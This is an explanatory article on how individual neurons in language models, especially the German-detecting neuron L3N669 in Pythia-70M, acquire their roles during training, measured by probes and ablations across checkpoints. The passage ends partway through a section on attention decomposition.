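# How individual neurons acquire their roles while a language model is trained

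## Neurons, checkpoints and how a neuron's role is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, start out random, and training adjusts them step by step. By the end, some parts of the model have recognisable roles. Neurons are among the smallest of these parts, and a few of them respond to something a person can name, such as French text or the end of a sentence. To find out how a neuron acquired its role, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at many points in training and measure the same neuron in each one.

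The best-known case is a neuron that separates German from English text in Pythia-70M, a small public model. Researchers want to know when such a role appears, whether it appears suddenly, and whether the neuron keeps it once other parts of the model rely on it. The answers depend a good deal on what they measure, because "role" covers several quantities that can diverge.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0.69 nats when *p* is 0.5, 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, and 0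 when *p* is 1. Papers often give a change in loss as a percentage, so a rise from 4.0 to 4.4 nats appears as 10%.

The models here are transformers. For each token position, a transformer holds a running state, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to (most papers call it the residual stream). In Pythia-70M the list has 512 entries. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current position's state. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, contain the neurons and work on each position separately.

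A neuron has a vector of input weights **r**, a bias *b* and a vector of output weights **w**. It takes the running state **x**, after a normalising step, and computes one number, its activation:

*a* = σ(**r** · **x** + *b*)

The activation function σ in these models is the GeLU, σ(*z*) = *z*Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and strongly negative ones come out near zero. The neuron then adds *a***w** to the running state. It therefore reduces 512 input numbers to the single number *a*, then produces 512 output numbers from it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the state into a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

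Most neurons respond to more than one feature and are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to exactly one is monosemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that fire on compound words such as "social security", and found many that seemed to detect them almost perfectly. When they tested the same neurons on a much larger body of text, the neurons also fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases.

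Part of the explanation is that Pythia-70M has only about 12,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of word sequences worth recognising. A model can still represent these sequences through superposition, which means storing more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with three neurons from a single layer. Each fired on "social security" and on many other things, but those other things differed between neurons, so the sum of the three activations identified the phrase almost perfectly.

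Superposition causes interference. When a shared neuron fires, it pushes later computation slightly towards every feature it helps to represent, including absent ones. This does little harm to features that represent word sequences, since only one sequence of a given length can end at a given token. It matters more for a feature such as the language of a text, which persists for hundreds of tokens alongside many other features. Gurnee and colleagues therefore guessed that such features would have dedicated neurons, and they found context neurons, which stay active throughout one kind of text. They didn't claim to have proven that these neurons are monosemantic, because a proof would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

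### Selectivity

What a neuron responds to is the easiest part of its role to measure. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text for every neuron in Pythia-70M. For each neuron they trained a probe, a small classifier that sees nothing except that neuron's activation. It is a logistic regression with two fitted numbers, *k* and *c*:

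probability of German = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ka* + *c*)))

With a single input, this amounts to a cutoff, so activations on one side count as German and the rest as English. The probe learned its cutoff from 16,000 examples and was scored on the remaining 4,000.

That score is F1. Precision *P* is the share of "German" verdicts that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of German examples that the probe catches. F1 combines them:

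F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A neuron with an F1 score of 0.67 may carry no information about language. On balanced data, a rule that calls everything German has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The useful range is therefore from 0.67 to 1. Quirke and colleagues also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a rule that always returns the same answer, and got similar results.

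A high F1 score also applies only to the contrast in the test set. A neuron that fired on Dutch as strongly as on German would score just as well on German against English. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were rare among the random non-title tokens in the probe's data. A probe also offers little evidence about causes, because it can detect information in an activation that the rest of the model doesn't use.

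### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers test whether a model uses a neuron by changing the neuron's activation. In mean ablation, they replace the activation with a fixed average and measure how much the model's loss increases. This increase is the neuron's total effect.

The measured increase in loss depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Gurnee and colleagues set their context neurons to zero. However, a neuron may seldom take that value, and later layers may have adjusted to a constant offset that it always supplies, in which case part of the increase in loss comes from removing the offset. Quirke and colleagues used the neuron's mean activation on English text. Later layers then receive the value they would typically get in English, so the increase in loss on German text measures how much the missing German signal contributed. A mean over German text would leave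 that signal almost intact, and a mean over mixed text would leave about half of it. Even with the English mean, a small increase does not prove that the model has no use for the information, because another neuron may also supply it.

A neuron's total effect combines a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the shift in the logits caused by the neuron's own output, which stays in the running state all the way to the unembedding. The indirect effect comes through later neurons and attention heads, which take the running state as input and so change their own outputs in response to what the neuron added. Quirke and colleagues separated the two effects by patching, which means overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another.

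To measure a neuron's direct effect, they ran the unmodified model on a text and saved the activations of every component after the neuron's layer. They then ran the same text with the neuron ablated and the later components fixed at their saved values. Because those components can't change in response to the ablation, any rise in loss comes from removing the neuron's own contribution to the logits.

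To measure the indirect effect, researchers reverse this arrangement. They first run the model with the neuron ablated and save the values that the later components produce. They then run it again with the neuron working normally, but give the later components the saved values. This restores the neuron's direct contribution, so the remaining increase in loss comes from how the later components change when the neuron is ablated. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

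A cheaper look at the direct route needs no text at all. Direct logit attribution multiplies the neuron's output weights by the unembedding vector **u**ₜ of a token *t*:

DLA(*t*) = **w** · **u**ₜ

The result shows how far each unit of activation raises or lowers that token's logit, if one ignores the final normalisation. Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in German and in English parliamentary text, dropped those without letters and those common to both lists, and kept 188 for each language. They then compared the neuron's average effect on the two sets, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, and a neuron that raises every token's logit equally changes no prediction.

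An invented example shows how much a neuron's selectivity can differ from its effect. Suppose a model has a running state of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, German "der" and English "the". One neuron's activation exceeds the probe's cutoff on 960 of 1,000 German tokens and 30 of 1,000 English ones. This gives it an excellent F1 of 0.965, with a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.960. Its activation averages 2.0 on German and 0.1 on English. Its output weights are (0.3, 0), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "der" and (1, −1) for "the".

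Suppose the rest of the model contributes (0, 0.2) to the state, and the next token is "der". With an activation of 2.0, the neuron brings the state to (0.6, 0.2), so the logits are 1.0 and 0.4. Ablation lowers the activation to 0.1, which changes the state to (0.03, 0.2) and the logits to 0.43 and −0.17. The gap between the logits is 0.6 in both cases, so the model gives "der" a probability of 0.65, for a loss of 0.44 nats, with or without the neuron. The neuron detects German very well, but ablating it doesn't change the loss because it adds the same amount to both logits.

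Now suppose further training adds a second neuron in a later layer. It subtracts 0.3 from the first number in the state, outputs the result if that is positive and zero otherwise, and adds its output to the second number. On the same German token it outputs 0.3. The gap between the logits widens to 1.5, the probability of "der" rises to 0.82 and the loss drops to 0.20. Ablating the first neuron reduces the second neuron's output to zero, and the loss returns to 0.44. In the patched runs, the first neuron's direct effect is zero and its indirect effect is 0.24 nats. Its weights and F1 are unchanged, so tracking only the probe would miss the change in its role.

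### The Pythia checkpoints

Few models allow this kind of before-and-after comparison, because most developers publish only the finished weights. The main exception for small models is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite that the research group EleutherAI built for the purpose. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. Among the other public suites surveyed in the paper, the most checkpoints was 30. The training text, a collection called the Pile, is overwhelmingly English, but it includes proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. Quirke and colleagues took their German and English test text from those proceedings.

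Pythia-70M has six layers with roughly 2,000 neurons in each. Researchers count both from zero, so L3N669, the German neuron, is number 669 in the fourth layer. The attention heads and neurons in each Pythia layer read the running state in parallel, so L3N669 can have indirect effects only through the last two layers.

One training step is one update of the weights. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

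Quirke and colleagues report their results by a checkpoint's position in that sequence rather than its step. TransformerLens, the software they credit, lets a user request a checkpoint by index or by value, according to its *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module* documentation. Counting from zero, every index from 11 upwards corresponds to step 1,000 × (index − 10).

| Checkpoint index | Training step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
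|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 12 | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 41.9 billion | 14% |
| 100 | 90,000 | 188.7 billion | 63% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

A graph plotted against the checkpoint index therefore has an uneven time axis. The first eleven checkpoints, up to checkpoint 10 at step 512, take up about 7% of its width but cover less than half a percent of training.

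The learning-rate warm-up also falls in this stretch. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Pythia's training raised it from near zero to its maximum over the first 1% of the run (1,430 steps, or 3 billion tokens), then lowered it slowly to a tenth of the maximum. Warm-up ends between checkpoints 11 and 12, close to where many abilities appear. For *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained Pythia variants with a warm-up ten times as long to isolate its effect.

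Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so any change within those gaps looks like a jump. Dahiya (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, narrowed the gaps for one model size by retraining the 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps and saving it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to 3,000 and every 200 after that. The retrained model's loss stays within 0.056 of the original's from step 2,000 onwards, but at step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287, so the exact timing of early learning can evidently vary between runs.

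### The same neuron in another checkpoint, and in another run

Within a single run, a neuron's index identifies it at every checkpoint because training never reorders the neurons. Each update makes a small change to the weights already stored at each position, so the weights of neuron 669 at step 20,000 are its weights at step 1,000 plus all the changes since. For tracking purposes it is the same neuron, though its role may have changed.

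A neuron's index has no meaning across training runs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input weights, biases and output weights, does not change what the model computes, because the layer adds up its neurons' contributions. The random initial weights determine which neuron starts out closer to which role. These weights are generated from a number called the random seed, so changing the seed changes which neurons start out closer to which roles.

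*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents nine further training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has new initial weights and differently composed batches of text, so researchers can check how much stays the same when these change. For the 160-million-parameter size, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card also lists runs that vary only the weights or only the data order. The runs learn on much the same timetable, but their answers to multiple-choice questions agree only moderately. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settles around 0.5.

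Individual neurons match far less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. For each neuron in one model they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Some correlation turns up by luck when there are so many candidates. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the best match they found that way:

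excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best match after mixing)

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2, a difference that surprised the researchers. They acknowledge that the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and a weaker match could still be meaningful.

A researcher who wants to find the German neuron in another run has to search from scratch, with a probe or by correlation, and may find several candidates or none. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses correlation and repeats the matching at successive checkpoints of five GPT-2 runs. Studies that follow a neuron by its index avoid the matching problem, but they trace the history of only one neuron in one run.

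## Up to mid-2023: selective neurons and the expectation of sudden learning

Before researchers tracked single neurons during a language model's training, they knew from image classifiers that a neuron can be highly selective without the network needing it. They also knew of one case in which language models acquire an ability abruptly. In March 2023, a theory appeared that treated all learning as a series of such jumps. Quirke and colleagues compared their results with this theory when they tracked the German neuron later that year.

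### Class-selective neurons in image models

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog. In these networks, a neuron is a filter that scans the whole image, and its activation is an average over positions. Many neurons respond more to one class than to others. Researchers had mostly tested the importance of such neurons by ablating them in finished networks, and their results conflicted. Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron it trained with, but not whether the network had to develop that neuron.

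Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training instead. They scored each neuron with an index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron that responds twice as strongly to its favourite class scores 0.33. They then added the network's average index to the quantity that training minimises:

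loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on small photographs, an α of −1 lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3 the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy matched that of the ordinary network. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. In ResNet20, trained on a different set of images, penalties could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% in ResNet18 when α was 5.

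Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. They searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied the course of training to find out why networks develop class-selective neurons at all. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a deeper network, for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, and finer measurements showed that the rise happened within the first 2,000 batches, about a fifth of that epoch. In the early and middle layers, selectivity then fell over three to five epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last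 layers it stayed high.

Ranadive and colleagues also ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. Even in the first epochs, ablating neurons at random did more damage, so the selective neurons never mattered more than the average neuron in those layers.

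The stronger evidence comes from the selectivity penalty, which Ranadive and colleagues applied to the early and middle layers at an α of −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the start were clearly less accurate, but when it began after one epoch or later, they did about as well as ordinary networks. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selectivity is critical in the first epoch. They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear function, so its early layers can pass a crude guess at the class straight through to the output. The selective neurons left at the end of training would be remnants of this shortcut.

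Two of their other results weaken the idea of a critical period. A network that trained under the penalty for only the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20, and an α of −1 from the start made little difference. The size of the penalty may also be part of the explanation. With an average index of 0.35, an α of −20 adds 7 to the loss, which is about the loss from guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). A penalty that large could disrupt an untrained network even if the network had no use for selective neurons.

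Ranadive and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to language models. One reason for doubt is that an image's class is the answer the network has to give, whereas recognizing that a text is German is only a step towards predicting the next token. A shortcut from early layers to the answer would therefore not explain a neuron that is selective for German text. Even so, their results show that a neuron can be selective at the end of training because of a use it had near the beginning.

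### Induction heads

The best evidence for abrupt change in language models concerned attention heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a passage, an induction head raises the probability of "ley" the next time "Durs" appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "ley" carries a record of "Durs". The later head, which is the induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

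Olsson and colleagues trained 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and saved snapshots during training. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads formed while the difference was rising. The overall loss curve, which normally flattens steadily, briefly became steeper. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the models became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

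Models with one layer showed none of this, as one would expect if the ability needs heads in two layers. Olsson and colleagues tested that explanation by altering the attention mechanism. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a vector, called a key, at each earlier position *j*. They mixed each key with the one before it:

new keyⱼ = *s* · keyⱼ + (1 − *s*) · keyⱼ₋₁

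The model learns the mixing weight *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. Since every position now carries information about the previous token, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired the ability, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they did without it. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models without neurons, almost all the benefit of context disappeared.

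The evidence for larger models was weaker, with no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model, taken at every doubling of the number of steps. For most of these models, the snapshots nearest the change fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. Some other development, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the gain. Later evidence supports a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on an artificial sequence task to chance.

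The timing of the change is also hard to interpret. In the small models it came between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and learning-rate warm-up lasted until 1.5 billion. Warm-up alone can't explain the timing, because the altered two-layer models had the same schedule and changed sooner. The data matter too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

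### The quantization model

If one ability can arrive suddenly, perhaps they all do. A language model's overall loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law in the amount of training. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this smooth fall could be compatible with every ability arriving suddenly.

They assume that prediction breaks down into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given skill or not, and it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law. If *k* = 1 is the most common skill, then the probability that a random token calls for skill *k* is

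*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is now a positive constant that describes the text, and ζ(α+1), the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all *k*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that the loss on it is *b* before the model learns the skill and *a* afterwards. A model with the first *n* skills then has an average loss of

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

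Replacing the sum with an integral gives

*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) / (α ζ(α+1)) × *n*^−α

so the part of the loss that training can still remove falls as a power of the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the model, and loss falls with size at the same exponent, α.

For training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, because rarer skills receive weaker training signals. If the first skill takes *T* steps, skill *n* takes *Tn*^(α+1). After *S* steps the model therefore has (*S*/*T*)^(1/(α+1)) skills, and

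*L*(*S*) − *a* ∝ *S*^(−α/(α+1))

The model still learns each skill suddenly. But learning skill *n* lowers the average loss by only (*b* − *a*)*p*ₙ, which is tiny for all but the most common skills, and the model learns different skills at different times. Thousands of these small drops add up to a loss curve that looks smooth.

They demonstrated this with an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth about one in 1,800. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss declined smoothly. But rare subtasks were learned sooner than the theory predicts. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as *p*ₖ^−0.81 instead of *p*ₖ^−1, and the loss fell with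 an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it fell at several. They interpret the gradual cases as tokens that draw on many skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since any smooth curve can count as a sum of jumps too small to see. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Since each size had only one training run, some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

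The theory also predicts exponents poorly. Loss falls with the size of Pythia models at an exponent of 0.083, which implies an exponent of 0.083/1.083, or 0.077, for training steps. The measured values are between 0.037 and 0.06. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory more often predicts too small an exponent, and proposes an alternative called the Domino model. In this model, the time to learn skill *n* grows only in proportion to *n* when the optimiser adapts the size of each update.

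### Predictions for a neuron and for a circuit

The quantization model describes skills, so it predicts how a neuron will develop only if we assume the neuron belongs to a particular skill. If a neuron carries out only skill *k*, its selectivity and the effect of ablating it should both stay near zero until about step *c*/*p*ₖ, for some constant *c*, and then rise together over a short stretch of training. A neuron for a pattern one tenth as common should appear after ten times as many steps, or about 6.5 times as many with the exponent from the artificial task. The theory includes no forgetting, so a neuron should keep a role once it has acquired it. A polysemantic neuron should acquire its roles in separate jumps.

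The prediction changes for a neuron that many skills share, as a language neuron might be. Suppose that every skill in a set *D* depends on it completely. The average cost of ablating it at step *S* is then

cost(*S*) = sum of *p*ₖ(*b* − *a*) over the skills in *D* that the model has learned by step *S*

Selectivity jumps once, but the average increase in loss from removing the neuron grows each time the model learns another skill. As an invented example, suppose four such skills apply to one token in 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000, each saves 2 nats where it applies, and *c* is 1. The average increase is then 0.0020 nats at step 1,000, 0.0030 at step 2,000, 0.0034 at step 5,000 and 0.0036 at step 10,000. With hundreds of skills, the jumps would blur into a smooth curve that rises quickly at first and then more slowly. A gradual rise in the average is therefore compatible with the theory,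 but a gradual rise for one particular word sequence is much harder to reconcile with it.

The theory's prediction for a circuit depends on whether the circuit's parts are useful on their own. An induction head is useless until an earlier head has copied the information it needs, so the connection between them should count as a single skill and appear all at once. If the parts have separate uses, each should appear at a time set by how often it is needed, and joining them is a further skill. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. In such a hierarchy, the parts cannot be joined until both have appeared. The joining should still happen suddenly for each word sequence, and it should lower the loss, because the theory only counts something as a skill if it improves prediction.

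### Context neurons in finished Pythia models

To test these predictions, researchers needed language-model neurons with recognisable roles. In May 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found many of them using a method called sparse probing. They trained probes that used at most *k* neurons, starting with up to 256 and repeatedly dropping those with the smallest weights. When *k* = 1, the probe identifies a single neuron. They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

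The features included nine European languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, such as patents and Wikipedia. For these, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage, since they couldn't know in advance which words would activate it. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they examined the best candidates token by token. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in others. They proposed that such neurons help the model distinguish identical tokens with different meanings. Some neurons didn't match the categories a person would use. Many neurons for code were inactive on comments within the code, and the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages.

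Ablating a context neuron (setting it to zero) raised the loss on the kind of text it responds to and barely changed the loss on other text. In Pythia-70M, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8%, compared with 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, so a single neuron may matter less as the number of neurons grows. Two measurements are too few to establish this, and the effect may also be smaller because other neurons in the larger model supply the same information.

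All these measurements were of finished models, and a neuron's final selectivity and the effect of ablating it are compatible with several training histories. The French neuron and the model's dependence on it might have appeared together in one jump. The neuron might have detected French for most of training before anything used it, or many other neurons might also have detected French early in training and later stopped. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show which history occurred, because a neuron in a large model is not a later stage of a neuron in a small one. Gurnee and colleagues suggested following their neurons through Pythia's checkpoints as future work.

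## Late 2023: how the German-detecting neuron in Pythia-70M formed

In November 2023, Quirke and colleagues followed context neurons through Pythia's checkpoints, as Gurnee and colleagues had suggested. In the 70-million-parameter model, they found hundreds of neurons that separated German from English, though they had expected only a few. Most of these neurons lost the ability almost as soon as they gained it.

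### 229 German detectors

At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted the one-neuron probe to every neuron in the model and scored it on 4,000 test examples from the European Parliament's proceedings. Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons, so a search through all 154 checkpoints takes about 1.9 million probes.

Quirke and colleagues counted a neuron as a German detector if its F1 score reached 0.85 at any checkpoint. They found 229, or 1.9% of the model's neurons. This standard is fairly lenient. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.85 means about 600 mistakes in 4,000 test examples, compared with 2,000 from guessing.

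The median score of the 229 neurons rose steeply around checkpoint 10 (step 512) and had dropped again by checkpoint 15 (step 5,000, or 3.5% of training). Only six checkpoints cover this rise and fall. The model's loss on German and English text fell sharply at about the same time, during the learning-rate warm-up. Researchers later tested whether the warm-up was responsible.

The selection rule exaggerates the drop. A neuron needed only one good checkpoint out of 154 to qualify, and any group chosen by its best scores will score lower at other checkpoints. Measurement error adds a little to the effect. With 4,000 test examples, the standard error of a score near 0.85 is about 0.006, so a neuron whose true score stayed at 0.84 would very probably cross the threshold at least once if each checkpoint were tested on fresh data.

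But errors of that size can't produce a steep fall, and selection alone can't explain why so many neurons peaked at about the same time. If scores only fluctuated, the peaks would be spread over the whole run and the median would be roughly flat. The early wave of German detectors therefore looks real. Its size is uncertain under this rule, because 229 is not the number of neurons that were selective at any one time. A fairer estimate of how many lost the role would count the neurons that were above 0.85 at checkpoint 10 but no longer above it at checkpoint 15.

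Quirke and colleagues tested whether the model used these neurons by ablating each one, fixing it at its mean activation on English text. Most of the ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. This is good evidence that a neuron can detect German without mattering much by itself, but weaker evidence that the model had no use for the group. Their graph shows only every tenth checkpoint, and only checkpoint 10 falls in the short period when most of the neurons were selective. They also ablated the neurons one at a time, while up to 228 others may have carried the same information.

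This second problem can hide a large effect. Suppose that 100 neurons each raise the logit of every German token by 0.03 on German text, and that without them the model would split its probability evenly between German and English tokens. Together they raise the German share from 50% to 95%. Ablating one of them increases the loss on a German token by 0.0014 nats, too little to see on a graph. Ablating all 100 increases it by 0.64 nats, about 450 times as much. Ablating the whole group at each checkpoint from 10 to 15 would show whether something similar happened in Pythia.

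### The neuron that stayed selective

L3N669 also became selective mostly around checkpoint 10, but its score kept rising when the other neurons' scores fell. It reached 0.90 by checkpoint 13 (step 3,000) and 0.97 by checkpoint 30 (step 20,000), the highest score of any neuron. With equal precision and recall, that is a drop from about 400 mistakes in 4,000 to about 120.

The neuron's formation looks sudden or gradual depending on which part of the curve one looks at. In their paper, Quirke and colleagues say that the model mostly learned the neuron in an early phase transition. In their abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they instead say that it formed gradually. Both descriptions fit the data, because the neuron made most of its improvement in the first 2% of training, then took another 17,000 steps to eliminate more than two thirds of its remaining mistakes.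 The quantization model predicts a short rise for a neuron with a single skill, so the slow later improvement is evidence against the simplest version of that model. But the later improvement could consist of many small skills, such as recognising German from rarer words, and an average score can't rule that out.

Ablating L3N669 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 (step 10,000), but by over 10% at checkpoint 100 (step 90,000). Most of the growth in the effect of ablation came after the neuron's score had levelled off. The effect grew partly because later layers came to depend on the neuron to predict common German word sequences, and partly because the neuron's direct effect on the output increased.

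Quirke and colleagues used direct logit attribution to examine the neuron's direct effect on the 188 frequent tokens from each language. Over training, L3N669 came to strongly raise the logits of the German tokens, while its average effect on the English tokens stayed close to zero. The neuron therefore makes common German words more likely when the text is German.

This gives a possible answer to how training could build a German detector before any other part of the model used it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of the neuron's activation *a* adds *d* to the logit of every German token and nothing to the English ones. Let *q* be the total probability that the model gives to German tokens. The effect of a small increase in activation on the loss *L* is then

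∂*L*/∂*a* = −*d*(1 − *q*) if the next token is German

∂*L*/∂*a* = *dq* if the next token is English

With a positive *d*, more activation lowers the loss on German text and raises it on English text. Training therefore adjusts the input weights to make the neuron more active on German and less active on English, which is what the probe rewards. If a neuron happens to be slightly more active on German, training also moves its output weights towards the German tokens to which the model has been giving too little probability. A slight initial preference can thus strengthen itself without help from later layers.

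The incentive is greatest when the model can't yet tell which language it is reading. Most of Pythia's training text is English, so without that information the model would give German tokens little probability, and *q* would be small. The neuron's direct effect is to raise the probability of common German words, which corrects the kind of single-token frequencies that models seem to learn at this stage. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) draws on earlier research suggesting that models first fit the frequencies of single tokens, then fit longer and longer token sequences.

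Quirke and colleagues make a similar but more modest claim, that the German detector forms partly by modelling how often German tokens occur. They show that the neuron's output weights have the pattern this claim predicts, but not that the pattern caused the neuron to become selective for German. The small effect of ablating the neuron at checkpoint 20 need not count against a causal role, because ablation measures how much the neuron already contributes, while training responds to how much a further change would help. A direct test would be to retrain the model with the neuron's path to the output blocked and see whether the neuron still learned to detect German.

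### How a neuron reads the language of a passage

A neuron's input comes only from the running state at its own position. Sometimes the current token is enough to identify the language. For example, "und" is almost certainly German. But "die" is a common article in German and a verb in English, and a comma could belong to either language. A neuron can stay active throughout a German passage only if attention heads bring information about the surrounding words to its position.

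Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention heads and neurons in the same layer of Pythia work in parallel, so first-layer neurons respond to the current token alone. L3N669 is in the fourth layer and can use the output of attention heads in the three layers before it. Quirke and colleagues concentrated on how the neuron affects the model's predictions, but the best account of how such a neuron gets its input comes from a different small model.

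Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where neurons do receive the output of the heads in their own layer. He separated each head's attention into a preference for certain positions and a preference for certain tokens. The share of attention that a head gives to token *x*ᵢ at position *i* is approximately

attentionᵢ = posᵢ *c*(*x*ᵢ) / (sum of posⱼ *c*(*x*ⱼ) over all positions *j* so far)

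Here posᵢ is the attention that position *i* would get if every token were the same, and *c*(*x*ᵢ) is the head's preference for the token *x*ᵢ. Replacing the true attention with this approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

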